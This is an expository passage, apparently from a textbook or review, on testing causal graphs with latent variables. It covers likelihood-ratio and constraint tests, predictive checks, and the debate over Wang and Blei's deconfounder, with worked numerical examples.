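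The alternative to averaging is to report the full range of answers. *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It* (Padh, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the researcher specifies which arrows they are sure about and which are impossible. The method then searches for the smallest and largest effects among all graphs that meet those constraints. In a four-variable example, only five graphs remain, and a computer can check each one. Larger problems have too many graphs to list, so the method searches with gradients and may miss the graph with the smallest or largest effect. It also assumes no latent variables, so every candidate graph gives a single effect.

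The same idea works for graphs with latent variables if each candidate contributes its own bounds. A researcher who is sure that either the complete graph or the front-door graph of smoking is right can report an effect of 6 to 46 percentage points, instead of the −27 to +73 from the graph that contains both. The narrower range is invalid if smoking acts directly on heart disease and a latent variable also confounds the two.

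## Testing the constraints that a latent structure implies

The range of effects across several candidate graphs narrows if the data can rule out some of the graphs. Researchers can try to rule out a graph by testing constraints that it implies, such as those that the algorithm of Sachs and colleagues lists. Each test gives a p-value, which is the probability, if the constraint holds, that chance alone would produce a violation at least as large as the one in the sample. If the p-value is below a chosen level, usually 5%, the researcher rejects the constraint and every graph that implies it.

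A pass means only that the test found no violation of the implied constraints. The sample may be too small to reveal a violation, or a different graph may imply the same constraints. Saturated models imply no constraints, so they pass every test. For example, if only smoking, hypertension and heart disease are recorded, no test can give evidence against either the complete graph or the front-door graph.

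### Fit of the whole model

The likelihood-ratio test compares the fitted model with a saturated one:

λ = 2 · (log L_saturated − log L_model)

By Wilks' theorem, λ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples if the model is correct and certain regularity conditions hold. The degrees of freedom equal the number of independent equations that the model implies. In the exercise example, the chain encouragement → exercise → fitness implies one equation, so the 5% test rejects the chain when λ exceeds 3.84.

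If the model is wrong, each record adds about twice the misfit to λ. The chain that omits motivation has a misfit of 0.0005 nats, so each record adds about 0.001. With 1,000 records, the test rejects the chain 17% of the time. Raising the rejection rate to 80% requires a λ of (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 7.85, or about 7,900 records.

Even a rejection would not show where the model is wrong, because a direct effect of encouragement on fitness would violate the same equation as the missing confounder does. Adding either one lets the model fit all six variances and covariances exactly, so no further test of these covariances can distinguish them.

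BIC works like a stricter version of this test. When two nested models differ by one parameter, the larger one has the better BIC if λ exceeds log n. With 1,000 records the threshold is 6.9, which corresponds to a test at the 0.9% level. With 10,000 it is 9.2, which corresponds to the 0.2% level.

Psychologists and social scientists often use structural equation models, which are usually linear models with latent variables. Because a large sample leads to the rejection of almost any simplified model, they also report fit indices, which measure the size of the misfit. Two common ones are the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) and the comparative fit index (CFI):

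RMSEA = √[(λ − d) / (d · n)]

CFI = 1 − (λ − d) / (λ₀ − d₀)

Here d is the number of degrees of freedom, λ₀ and d₀ belong to a model in which all observed variables are independent, and negative differences count as zero. By a common convention, a model fits well if its RMSEA is below about 0.06 and its CFI is above about 0.95. With unlimited data, the chain without motivation easily meets both criteria, with an RMSEA of 0.032 and a CFI of 0.998, although its estimate of the effect of exercise is 60% too large.

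The bias in that estimate is 0.3 in every row of this table:

| Coefficient of encouragement | Records needed to reject the chain with 80% probability | RMSEA with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 240 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 7,900 | 0.032 |
| 0.01 | 790,000 | 0.003 |

### How latent variables disturb the theory

Wilks' theorem requires every parameter to have a noticeable effect on the observed distribution near its true value. In *A Note on Likelihood Ratio Tests for Models with Latent Variables*, Chen, Moustaki and Zhang (2020) show what happens when this condition fails, using 5,000 simulated datasets, each with 5,000 records of six variables that shared one latent factor. Testing the one-factor model against a saturated model worked as the theorem predicts, but testing it against a two-factor model at the 5% level rejected the correct one-factor model 10.8% of the time.

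The reason is visible in the covariances. In the two-factor model, the covariance of variables i and j is

a_i1 · a_j1 + a_i2 · a_j2

where a_i1 and a_i2 are the effects of the two factors on variable i. If the second factor does not exist, all its effects are zero, and raising them to a small number ε changes the covariances only by ε². The data therefore contain almost no information about these effects near zero. A researcher who adds latent variables until the test stops rejecting will add too many more often than the nominal level suggests.

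The theorem also fails when a parameter lies at the edge of its allowed range. A latent variable's variance, for example, cannot be negative. If the true variance is zero, the best estimate is exactly zero in about half of all samples, and λ is then zero too. A nominal 5% test for the latent variable's existence therefore rejects only 2.5% of the time, which makes it too cautious.

Some models have singular points, where the set of possible distributions crosses itself or has a sharp corner. *Algebraic Techniques for Gaussian Models* gives an example in which X1 and X2 are independent both overall and given X3. For Gaussian variables, X3 must then be uncorrelated with X1 or with X2, so the model consists of two surfaces that cross where all three variables are uncorrelated. At the crossing, λ behaves like the smaller of two dependent chi-squared variables, because the fit can use whichever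 surface is closer to the data. *Likelihood ratio tests and singularities* shows that λ has a limiting distribution under mild conditions. But its calculations for a simple two-factor model suggest that this distribution depends on unknown parameters, in which case no fixed critical value is right.

A correct structure may also appear wrong if the fitting algorithm gets stuck at a local maximum, because λ is then too large in a test against the saturated model. With 20 binary variables, the table for the saturated model has more than a million cells, most of them empty. Chen and colleagues recommend tests that use only part of the information in such tables.

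Latent variables also cause a problem for BIC, which approximates the probability of the data averaged over all parameter values by assuming that the likelihood has a single rounded peak. *Scores for Learning Discrete Causal Graphs with Unobserved Confounders* (Bellot, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2024) shows that inequality constraints can produce a ridge instead. Suppose that in the trial with phone calls and letters, nobody takes the drug and half of the patients recover. Patients who always recover then look the same in the data as those who recover only without the drug, so the likelihood stays the same if one group's share grows and the other's shrinks by the same amount.

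BIC then penalizes the model for parameters that add nothing to its fit. In the chain V1 → V2 → V3 → V4 with a binary latent confounder U of V2 and V4, the model has 12 parameters, but the observed distributions have only 10 dimensions. The two extra parameters add 2 · log n to the penalty, or about 14 points with 1,000 records.

To avoid this, Bellot and colleagues average the log-likelihood over many parameter values, drawn from a distribution in which the likelihood is raised to the power 1/log n to flatten its peaks and ridges. Under two assumptions about how the models differ in fit and complexity, with enough data the score ranks a graph that can produce the true distribution above one that cannot, even when only an inequality separates them. Among nested models that can produce it, the smallest ranks highest. Observationally equivalent graphs still get the same score.

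The nested Markov model offers a simpler solution. Evans notes that it has a known dimension and no singular points as long as all observed probabilities are positive, so both the likelihood-ratio test and BIC work normally. However, a test of this model does not check the inequality constraints.

### Testing one constraint at a time

Testing each constraint separately can help to locate an error. For Gaussian variables, a test of conditional independence computes a partial correlation and compares it with its standard error. For categorical variables, it checks for an association within each group of records with the same values of the conditioning variables. Such tests can reject the plain four-variable chain if a latent variable confounds V2 and V3, or V3 and V4, but they miss a confounder of V1 and V2.

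Conditional independence between continuous variables is hard to test without assumptions about the form of their relationships. Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) recall a theorem that no nonparametric test keeps its false rejection rate at the chosen level for all distributions (*Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*). In practice, the false rejection rate can also rise with the number of conditioning variables.

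Verma constraints can expose errors that tests of conditional independence miss. Suppose the true confounder acts on V3 and V4, but the model places it on V2 and V4. The model's only conditional independence, between V1 and V3 given V2, also holds in the data. But the Verma constraint generally fails, because V4 depends on V2 given V3, and V1 changes the distribution of V2.

Bhattacharya and Nabi use such a constraint to test the front-door model of smoking (A), hypertension (M) and heart disease (Y). They add a fourth variable Z, past hypertension, which may influence smoking and current hypertension but must not influence heart disease directly. One version of the test has four steps:

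1. Fit a model for the probability of M given A and Z.
2. Choose a fixed value a for smoking, and weight each record by P(M | A = a, Z) / P(M | A, Z).
3. In the weighted data, fit one regression of Y on M and another of Y on M and Z.
4. Reject the constraint if including Z improves the fit significantly.

Adding a direct effect of smoking on heart disease, a latent confounder of smoking and hypertension, or a latent confounder of hypertension and heart disease to the graph removes the constraint. The test can therefore detect the omission of any of these, provided that Z is related to smoking, and to heart disease given A and M, and that no influences cancel exactly. But adding a direct effect of Z on heart disease also removes the constraint while leaving the effect of smoking identifiable, so a rejection doesn't prove that the effect of smoking is unidentifiable.

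Bhattacharya and Nabi simulated data from two graphs that satisfy the constraint and two that violate it. As the sample grew from 200 to 20,000 records, the tests soon accepted the correct graphs about 95% of the time, as a 5% test should, and accepted the wrong ones less often. With 5,000 records, the average bias of the estimated effect was 0.04 when a test correctly accepted the model and 0.28 when it wrongly accepted it.

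They also applied a nonparametric version to data from the Framingham Heart Study. It did not reject the front-door model (p = 0.5), which estimated the effect of smoking at 1.4 percentage points. This is weak support because the model is the null hypothesis, and an imprecise test is less likely to reject it even if it is wrong. The same version was unstable in small simulated samples.

These tests can also require large samples. In the earlier coin-flip example, a direct effect of V1 on V4 moved one side of the Verma constraint from 60% to 65%. Detecting this difference with 80% probability takes about 6,400 records.

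A test of the instrumental inequalities adds a proportion from one group to a proportion from the other and checks whether the sum exceeds 1 by more than chance would explain. In the phone calls and letters example, where the sum was 1.2, about 230 patients are enough to detect the violation with 80% probability, even after correcting for testing four inequalities. In the nurses' visits trial, all four inequalities hold, so no sample, however large, would reveal that the assignment affected recovery directly.

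For tetrads, the test computes c12 · c34 − c13 · c24 from the sample covariances and divides it by its standard error. It can detect when the four variables split into two pairs with separate latent causes, but not when only the fourth variable has a separate latent cause. Nonlinear effects can make the test reject a model with the right number of latent variables.

Weak correlations cause a different problem. If the four covariances in the difference are all zero, the usual formula for the standard error is not valid. A nominal 5% Wald test, which divides the estimate by its standard error, then rejects only about 0.02% of the time for four independent variables. *Wald tests of singular hypotheses* (2013) covers such cases. *Likelihood ratio tests and singularities* notes that researchers can avoid the problem in one-factor models by choosing variables with strong enough correlations for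 the sample size.

### Testing many constraints at once

A large graph can imply thousands of conditional independences. If the graph is correct and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one of k tests at the 5% level rejects is 1 − 0.95^k. This is 40% for 10 tests, 64% for 20 and 99.4% for 100. A researcher who discards a graph after any rejection will therefore almost always discard a large graph, even if it is correct.

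The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. It works whether or not the tests are independent, but it reduces power. If the exercise constraint were one of 20, its test would need about 15,000 records instead of 7,900 to detect the missing confounder with 80% probability. A single likelihood-ratio test of all 20 constraints would need roughly 21,000 if only the exercise constraint were false, because the other 19 add noise to λ.

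Eulig and colleagues instead ask whether a graph fits the data better than chance. For each variable, their method tests whether it is independent of its non-descendants given its parents, and counts the violations. It then shuffles the variable names on the graph many times and recounts. The p-value is the share of shuffled graphs with no more violations than the original. Shuffling preserves the number of tests and the sizes of the conditioning sets, so the counts are comparable.

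They tried this on three real datasets for which experts had proposed a graph:

| Dataset | Variables | Records | Violated independences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein signalling in human T cells | 11 | 853 | 8% |
| Fuel consumption of cars | 6 | 398 | 50% |
| Response times in a cloud application | 39 | 432 | 22% |

All three rates exceed the 5% that valid tests would produce for a correct graph, but all three graphs did significantly better than their shuffled versions. The method did not reject the true graph in simulations with enough data, though it rejected graphs from simulated experts who knew the arrows among at most 60% of the variables.

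A graph can do better than random graphs and still contain serious errors, and the method tests graphs without latent confounders. It also needs a graph with distinctive independences. In the three-variable exercise chain, two of the six labellings imply the same independence, so at least a third of the shuffled graphs always do as well as the original. Eulig and colleagues check for this first and treat such a graph as one their test cannot falsify.

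### Comparing graphs learned from different variables

Independence tests are less informative about a graph when an algorithm built it from the same independences. *Self-Compatibility* (Faller, Vankadara and colleagues, 2023) proposes running the algorithm on several overlapping subsets of the variables and checking whether the results contradict each other. In one example, an algorithm that relies on conditional independences concludes from X, Y and Z1 that X causes Y, but from X, Y and Z2 that Y causes X. At least one conclusion is wrong because of an exact cancellation in the distribution, so more records would not remove the contradiction.

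Contradictions are common even when the algorithm's assumptions hold, because samples are finite. Faller and colleagues therefore use the share of contradictory causal claims as a score. They tested it on 100 simulated linear datasets, some with hidden variables, using an algorithm that allows for latent confounders. After they adjusted for how densely connected the true graph was, the score had a correlation of 0.52 with the number of errors in the learned graph. When they used the score to choose between two settings of the algorithm, they got the more accurate graph in 68% of the datasets and the less accurate one in 28%.

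A good score is necessary but not sufficient. Faller and colleagues describe an algorithm that sorts the variables by how unpredictable they are, draws an arrow from each variable to all later ones, and adds a latent confounder to every pair. Its graphs never contradict one another because they don't identify any effects. A bad score does not prove that a particular graph is wrong, because the algorithm may find the correct graph from all the variables and still make mistakes on subsets.

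### Evidence from a single extreme event

When a cloud service or a machine fails, several measurements may become extreme at once. Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026), in *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, use such an event to test a causal graph. They assume that something disturbed the mechanism of one or more known variables, the root causes, while all other mechanisms worked normally. If the graph is correct, the other variables should have ordinary values given their parents, even if the parents' values are extreme.

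For each of these other variables, the method uses past data to compute how unusual its value is given its parents. Under the correct graph, and with continuous variables, the resulting p-values are independent, so the method can combine them. Suppose there are three, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.001. Their product is q = 0.0002, and Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of

q · [1 − log q + (log q)² / 2] ≈ 0.009

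The graph fails the test at the 5% level. Orchard and colleagues prove that the false rejection rate stays at the chosen level. They also show that a strong enough outlier is likely to reveal some errors, such as a reversed arrow, or a variable that the event affected without affecting its parents in the graph. If the root causes are unknown but there is an upper limit on their number, the method repeats the test for every possible set of that size and takes the largest p-value.

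A calculation for the exercise example shows how an outlier can also reveal a latent confounder. Suppose an event unrelated to motivation raises exercise by ten standard deviations. The chain without motivation predicts a fitness of 8, with a standard deviation of 0.95, while the true average is 5. A 5% test of fitness alone would have an 87% chance of rejecting the chain after this one event, whereas an 80% chance requires 7,900 ordinary records. This assumes that the relationship stays linear that far from the usual data and that the event affects fitness only through exercise.

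Orchard and colleagues used data from an online-shop application to test the graph that engineers obtain by reversing the map of which service calls which. The graph did better than random in every scenario on the permutation test of Eulig and colleagues, but the outlier tests rejected it more often than the 5% level would explain. Under heavy traffic, the outlier tests rejected it for almost all the anomalies tested. For an optical experiment with a well-understood causal structure, they rejected the graph no more often than expected by chance.

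### Hidden memory in time series

In a time series, a slowly changing latent variable can make one observed variable appear to cause another. Adedayo (2026), in *Conditioning-Depth Diagnostics for Hidden Memory in Temporal Causal Discovery*, looks for signs of this by learning the graph repeatedly, conditioning on more of the past each time but reporting only effects over one time step. If the latest observations contain everything relevant to predicting the next ones, adding older observations should not change the graph. If a hidden process also carries information forward, older observations may still help with prediction, and adding them can make arrows appear or disappear.

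Adedayo simulated ten variables over 2,000 time steps, with ten repetitions. The graph never changed without a latent variable. Adding a slowly changing common cause changed it in all ten repetitions under one learning algorithm and in eight under another.

Adedayo found no significant evidence of hidden memory in recordings of neural activity. The number of connections fell when the method first included older observations and then levelled off, which hidden memory could explain, but the change was not significantly larger than those in 200 artificial datasets generated from a model without hidden memory. Even a significant result would not have proved a latent confounder, since measurement effects, omitted time lags or a drifting system can cause the same instability.

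### Tests that can answer "cannot be decided"

A conventional test either rejects a hypothesis or does not, and it is easy to mistake "not rejected" for "true". Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Partially-Identifiable Causal Queries Using Ternary Tests*, add a third answer for observed distributions that are compatible with both the hypothesis and its opposite. For the instrumental inequalities, their test first checks whether every value of the instrument occurs in the data. If one is missing, the answer is "cannot be decided". Otherwise, the test checks the inequalities. A pass shows only that the data are compatible with the inequalities, not that the instrument is valid.

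Their other example is the question of whether the recovery rate would reach some threshold if everyone took a drug. If this rate could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, as in the earlier example, the correct answer is "yes" for a threshold of 30%, "no" for 95% and "cannot be decided" for 60%.

With a finite sample, the method combines two ordinary tests. It returns "no" if the upper bound is significantly below the threshold. Otherwise, it returns "cannot be decided" if the lower bound is significantly below the threshold, and "yes" if it is not. "Yes" is therefore the default, and Bhadane and colleagues do not claim to control the risk of returning it when the question is undecidable.

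In small samples, the method can answer "yes" when the true bounds leave the question undecided. Suppose that of ten patients, four took the drug and recovered, one took it and did not recover, and five did not take it. For a threshold of 60%, neither test rejects, so the method answers "yes", although the true bounds may be 40% and 90%. With 100 patients in the same proportions, the second test rejects and the answer changes to "cannot be decided".

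## Predictive checks and the dispute over the deconfounder

Unlike a constraint test, a predictive check doesn't require researchers to derive anything from the graph first. They simulate data from the fitted model and compare them with the real data, which also works for models far too large for the constraint-listing algorithms. Between 2018 and 2020, statisticians argued over the deconfounder, a method that uses such a check in causal inference. If a model of the causes passes the check, the method treats the model's latent variable as a stand-in for the unmeasured confounders.

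### How a predictive check works

A posterior predictive check has four steps:

1. Draw parameter values from the posterior, which is their probability distribution given the data.
2. Use these values to simulate a dataset as large as the real one. The simulation generates latent variables too, but keeps only the observed ones.
3. Compute a chosen statistic, such as a correlation, in the simulated data.
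4. Repeat this many times, and count how often the simulated statistic is lower than the real one.

The resulting share is the predictive score. A score near 0 or 1 means that the model rarely produces data like the real data.

This check is lenient because it tests the model on the same data used to fit its parameters. A held-out check hides part of the data during fitting. Wang and Blei (2019), in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, describe a version for records with many variables, such as the cast lists of films. They hide randomly chosen entries of each list, fit the model to the rest, and infer each film's latent variable from the visible entries. They then use the model to simulate the hidden entries.

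Wang and Blei's statistic is the average log-probability of the hidden entries given the latent variable. The score is the share of simulated entries with a lower log-probability than the real ones. A score of about 0.5 is ideal, and a score near zero means the real entries are much less probable under the model than the ones it generates. Wang and Blei accept any model that scores above 0.1, a threshold they call subjective.

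### Why the choice of statistic matters

Both versions of the check depend on the model only through its observed distribution. The complete graph and the front-door graph of smoking have the same best-fitting distribution, so they generate the same simulated data and no statistic can distinguish them. Hiding some variables makes no difference, because both models predict the hidden values from the visible ones in the same way.

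A model that does imply constraints can still pass a check if the statistic doesn't test them. In the exercise example, with 1,000 records and a coefficient of 0.5 for the doctor's encouragement, the chain that omits motivation can match every mean and variance, as well as the covariance of exercise and fitness. A check on any of these gives a score near 0.5, however large the sample.

A better statistic is the partial correlation of encouragement and fitness given exercise, which the chain requires to be zero. It has a standard deviation of about 0.03 in the simulated data but is about −0.18 in the real data, so almost no simulated dataset comes close. If the coefficient of encouragement is 0.1, the real partial correlation is only about −0.03, and 16% of the simulated datasets have a lower one. That score would pass Wang and Blei's threshold, although the bias is the same.

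### The deconfounder

Suppose a film producer wants to know how much each actor adds to a film's revenue. Genre affects both casting and revenue, but the data do not include it. Wang and Blei's idea is that a confounder of many causes leaves a trace in them. Action films tend to cast the same actors, so these actors appear together more often than chance would explain, and this pattern may contain what the producer needs to know about genre. CEVAE needs separate proxies for the confounder, whereas here the causes themselves act as proxies. The method has four steps:

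1. Fit a factor model to the causes, in which a latent variable Z makes them independent of one another.
2. Run the held-out check, and try a different factor model if the score is too low.
3. Compute the average value of Z for each record, given its causes. This is the substitute confounder.
4. Regress the outcome on the causes and the substitute. The coefficients of the causes are the estimated effects.

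Wang and Blei argue that if the causes are independent given Z, then Z must contain every confounder that affects two or more of them, because a missing one would leave them dependent. A confounder that affects only one cause doesn't create this dependence, so they assume that the data include all such confounders. They consider this weaker than the usual assumption that the data include every confounder. For example, a confounder is unlikely to affect only one of 100,000 genetic variants.

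The formal theorems also require the causes to "pinpoint" the substitute, meaning that they determine its value exactly. Noisy causes can generally do this only in the limit, as their number grows without bound while the latent variable keeps a fixed number of dimensions. The theorem about changing all the causes at once also requires that the substitute does not interact with the causes and that it changes only in jumps as they vary, as a record's cluster label does.

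In Wang and Blei's first experiment, the factor model that passed the predictive check gave more accurate effect estimates than the one that failed. They took survey data on 9,708 people, used marital status and exposure to smoking as the causes, and simulated medical expenses as the outcome. The hidden confounder was the age at which each person last smoked. A linear factor model scored 0.03 and failed, while a quadratic one scored 0.12 and passed. With the better of two outcome regressions, the mean squared error of the estimated effects was 0.248 for the linear model and 0.175 for the quadratic one. It was 0.245 without adjustment and 0.051 with adjustment for the true confounder.

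### The true factor model can give the wrong effects

D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, gives a linear counterexample in which the factor model is correct and the effects remain undetermined. Here is a version with numbers. Three causes depend on one confounder and have no effect on the outcome:

A_j = U + e_j, for j = 1, 2, 3

Y = U + e_Y

U and all the noise terms are independent, with variance one. Each cause then has a covariance of 1 with Y, and the variance of Y is 2. Now suppose instead that each cause has an effect β on the outcome:

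Y = β · (A_1 + A_2 + A_3) + γ · U + e_Y

The covariance of each cause with Y is now 4β + γ, which equals 1 whenever β = (1 − γ) / 4. If the noise in Y has variance (5 − γ²) / 4, the variance of Y is 2 again. All of these models therefore have the same observed distribution:

| Effect of U on Y (γ) | Effect of each cause on Y (β) | Noise variance of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
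| 2 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| −2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The effect of each cause can be anything between −0.31 and 0.81. Every row has the same, true model of the causes, so a held-out check on the causes gives the same result for each row. Wang and Blei also recommend a check on the outcome regression, but it cannot distinguish the rows either, because the joint distribution of causes and outcome is the same in all of them.

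D'Amour's second argument covers factor models that the distribution of the causes determines uniquely, such as a binary U with at least three binary causes. The data then show how common each value of U is among people with a given combination of causes and how many of those people recover, but not whether the people with U = 1 are the ones who recover.

Suppose U equals 1 for 20% of the population and for 50% of the people with a certain combination of causes, and half of the people with that combination recover. The share of the population that would recover if everyone had that combination depends on how recovery relates to U among the people who have it. The share is 50% if recovery is unrelated to U, 20% if exactly those with U = 1 recover, and 80% if exactly those with U = 0 recover. D'Amour proves that without restrictions on how the outcome depends on U and the causes, the effect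 is identifiable only if there is no confounding.

More informative causes do not remove the problem. In a *Comment* of the same year, D'Amour points out that if the causes reveal U exactly, everyone with the same causes has the same U. But the adjustment formula also requires outcomes for people with those causes and every other value of U, and no such people exist. The causes therefore cannot both determine U and vary independently of it.

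### Independent causes with a confounded outcome

In *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"*, Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019) object to inferring from the causes' independence that there is no confounding. Confounding concerns the relationship between the causes and the potential outcomes, which are the outcomes each person would have under different settings of the causes. A model of the causes alone contains no information about this relationship.

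Their follow-up note, *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2020), gives a small example that can be restated in medical terms. Two drugs have no effect, and half of all patients recover with or without them. Among those who recover, half get only the first drug and half get only the second. Among the rest, half get both and half get neither.

Knowing whether a patient takes one drug does not help to predict whether they take the other, or whether they would recover anyway. The drugs therefore show no dependence for a factor model to explain, and the model passes the check. But everyone who takes exactly one drug recovers, and nobody else does. A flexible outcome regression would imply that each drug cures everyone when taken alone and that the two cancel each other out.

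The 2019 comment also warns that the substitute may include variables that researchers should not adjust for. For example, doctors sometimes prescribe one medicine to treat another's side effects. A latent variable that makes the two medicines independent has to represent those side effects, which are part of how the first medicine affects the patient. Adjusting for them distorts the estimate of the first medicine's total effect.

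### Wang and Blei's replies

In a reply with the same title as their original paper, Wang and Blei (2019) defend the theory using the pinpointing requirement. A variable connected to only one cause can be inferred only from that cause, and a single noisy measurement cannot determine it exactly, so a pinpointed substitute cannot contain it. They also say that they do not recommend the method when the causes affect one another. Both answers are consistent with the theorems, but the held-out check does not establish that the substitute is pinpointed or that the causes do not affect one another. In their smoking experiment, Wang and Blei added a third cause that depended directly on marital status, and the factor models still passed with scores of 0.28 and 0.20.

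Wang and Blei (2020), in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder*, restate the assumptions, using a refinement suggested by Imai and Jiang. They define a multi-cause separator as the smallest variable that makes the causes independent, provided that it does not fully determine any of them. The method then rests on two assumptions:

- Some multi-cause separator, together with the measured covariates, makes all the causes jointly independent of the potential outcomes.
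- A single function of the causes pinpoints every multi-cause separator.

The second assumption implies that only one separator exists. If a factor model finds that separator, the first assumption guarantees that it removes the confounding. The drug example violates the first assumption, because the two drugs jointly determine who would recover anyway. Wang and Blei concede that a closely related counterexample satisfied their original wording of the assumption about single-cause confounders, but not the new wording.

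In an update to their note, Ogburn and colleagues agree that the new assumptions are sufficient to remove confounding, and call the result unsurprising. They add that it creates a problem for the original theorems. If the substitute is the true confounder and also a function f of the causes, the average outcome for causes a and confounder value z is defined only when z = f(a). No record can have any other combination, just as no record can have A = 1 and A² = 10. D'Amour described this dilemma, which remains even when the substitute is perfect.

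### What plain regression achieves under the same assumptions

Pinpointing also weakens the case for using a factor model at all. Grimmer, Knox and Stewart (2020) point out in *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models* that the substitute is a function of the causes, so adding it to a sufficiently flexible regression on the causes provides no new information. In the linear case, the substitute is a weighted sum of the causes, so a regression that includes both has no unique solution. The published implementations get an answer by penalizing large coefficients or by adding random noise to the substitute.

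Their main theorem concerns data in which the causes pinpoint the confounder and have constant effects on the outcome. As the numbers of records and causes grow, the estimates from any consistent version of the deconfounder and from a flexible regression of the outcome on the causes alone converge to the same values, the true effects. Wang and Blei had used plain regression as the biased baseline their method was supposed to improve on.

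In the linear example, extended from three causes to m, plain regression estimates the effect of each cause as 1 / (m + 1), while the true effect is zero. The bias is 0.25 with three causes and 0.01 with 99. The theorem covers only a finite number of effects at a time, so it does not rule out a large error when all the causes change together. Regression predicts that raising every cause by one unit would change the outcome by m / (m + 1), which is 0.75 with three causes and 0.99 with 99. The true change is zero, so this error grows as the errors for individual causes shrink.

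The bias in the individual effects vanishes only if the sum of the confounder's squared effects on the causes grows without limit as causes are added. D'Amour constructed a sequence of linear models in which each of the confounder's effects shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of causes, so the sum stays constant. The range of possible individual effects then remains equally wide relative to the true effects, however many causes there are. Grimmer and colleagues also prove that with finitely many causes, the deconfounder is inconsistent for a broad class of models with continuous causes. Plain regression has the same weakness, so it is not a safe alternative.

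One popular variant, common in genetics, estimates the effects of a few causes while adjusting for the substitute and leaving out the other causes. It can fail even where plain regression succeeds. In a simulation where every cause had an effect of 10, this variant's average error was 10 with three causes and 10 with 200, while the error of plain regression fell from 0.333 to 0.011. The variant fails because the causes, though independent given the true confounder, remain slightly dependent given its estimate, and the effects of the many omitted causes add up.

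### Does passing the check predict accurate effects?

In Appendix F of their paper, Grimmer and colleagues test the predictive check on 10,000 simulated records of 100 causes, all influenced by one latent confounder. They fitted a factor model with several layers of latent variables. The average error of the estimated effects was about the same whether or not the model passed the check. Some models that passed had very large errors, and some that failed had small ones. Among the models that passed, the average error was 5.8 times that of plain regression. A substitute confounder from principal component analysis, a much simpler method, gave 1.8 times the error of plain regression.

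This simulation used only the variant that omits most of the causes. That variant's accuracy depends on the effects of the omitted causes, which a check on the factor model does not measure, so the result is weaker evidence against the version that keeps all the causes. For that version, Grimmer and colleagues cite Imai and Jiang's objection that the check is poorly suited to testing the most important constraint, that the causes are independent given the substitute. The log-probability combines many features of the hidden causes, so a violation of independence may barely change it.

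They also repeated Wang and Blei's smoking experiment with fixed true effects and found that the results depended heavily on the random starting point. Across four fits of the same two-dimensional quadratic model, the error for one effect ranged from 12% below that of plain regression to 32% above it.

The film study applies the method to real data on 901 actors and 2,828 films. Wang and Blei tried four factor models, and three passed the check, with scores between 0.12 and 0.15. They reported that the method lowered the estimated contribution of the casts of blockbuster series such as *The Avengers*, and took this as a sign that it had captured the effect of belonging to a series.

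Grimmer and colleagues reran the analysis with one of the factor models that had passed. The actor with the largest estimated effect was Stan Lee, the comic-book writer, who appears in Marvel films for a total of about 200 seconds. According to the model, each cameo multiplied a film's revenue by 9.29, which adds up to $15.5 billion. Plain regression gave almost the same multiplier, 9.31, so the substitute had removed almost none of the confounding here. When Grimmer and colleagues fitted the factor model again, Courteney Cox had the largest estimated effect, with a multiplier of 15.32.

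Nobody knows the true effects, but a film's budget is an obvious confounder of many causes, because it pays for stars and reflects the studio's expectations. Adjusting for budget instead of the substitute confounder reduced the largest factor to 6.93, and Lee dropped out of the top five. The deconfounder was supposed to remove the need to measure such confounders. After seeing a draft of the critique, Wang and Blei posted an implementation that adjusts for budget and running time.

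### What each side established, and later results

Wang and Blei showed that a factor model can recover a confounder if many causes jointly reveal it exactly and it is the only source of confounding. Their critics accept this, but showed that even the true factor model leaves the effects of finitely many causes undetermined unless researchers add assumptions about the outcome. Wang and Blei accept that some assumptions can't be checked, and wrote in 2020 that the method does not remove the need to measure confounders. Ogburn and colleagues agree that related methods can work in genetics, where the same ancestry shapes the trait and all the genetic variants, so the ancestry can be inferred from the variants.

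D'Amour suggests a narrower use for factor models, for cases where researchers want the effects of a few causes and can compute the confounder from the other causes. If all the causes are independent given this computed variable, and no confounder affects only one cause, researchers can adjust for the other causes directly. They would then use the check for independence to decide whether to estimate an effect at all, which requires a test with enough power to detect any remaining dependence.

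Later work has not overturned the critics' result. *Debiasing Recommendation by Learning Identifiable Latent Confounders* (2023) applies the result to online recommendations, where the causes are the items a user sees. It gives an example in which the causes uniquely determine the substitute confounder, but the user's response to an item still cannot be identified.

The main positive result concerns the method as a statistical procedure and makes no causal claim. Adams and Hansen (2024), in *Substitute adjustment via recovery of latent variables*, show that the substitute can estimate the association between one variable and the outcome, adjusted for the latent variable, if the explanatory variables are independent given the latent variable. They also derive finite-sample error bounds for the case where the latent variable takes finitely many values. The adjusted association need not be a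 causal effect. Adams (2024), in *Causal Inference and Causal Discovery with Latent Variables*, shows that causal effects are identifiable in a model where the causes have linear effects that do not interact with the confounder, provided the distribution of the causes is enough to recover the confounder.

Khot, Oprescu and colleagues (2026) extend the method to spatial data in *Spatial Deconfounder*, where they study the effect of air pollution on deaths when weather confounds the two. They treat pollution in neighbouring areas as the additional causes and assume that the hidden confounder varies smoothly across space. In their tests on environmental, health and social data, this approach reduced bias compared with standard spatial methods. Their proof that the effect is identifiable also assumes that the reconstructed confounder and the measured covariates capture all the confounding, so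 a purely local confounder could still bias the result.

*Shrinkage priors for Bayesian Substitute Confounders* (2026) accepts that confounding shared by many causes is generally insufficient to identify their effects, and focuses on making the estimates more stable. It says the missing information could come from restrictions on the outcome model, a narrower causal question, or additional variables such as instruments.

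## Checks that use experiments, several environments or extra variables

The complete graph and the front-door graph of smoking fit the same records perfectly, so more records of the same kind cannot distinguish them, but an experiment can. If an experiment isn't possible, data from a second setting or on another variable sometimes help, but they require new assumptions.

### Predicting an experiment

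A researcher can fit a model to observational data, use it to predict the result of an experiment, and compare the prediction with what happens. The experimental data must not be used to build the model.

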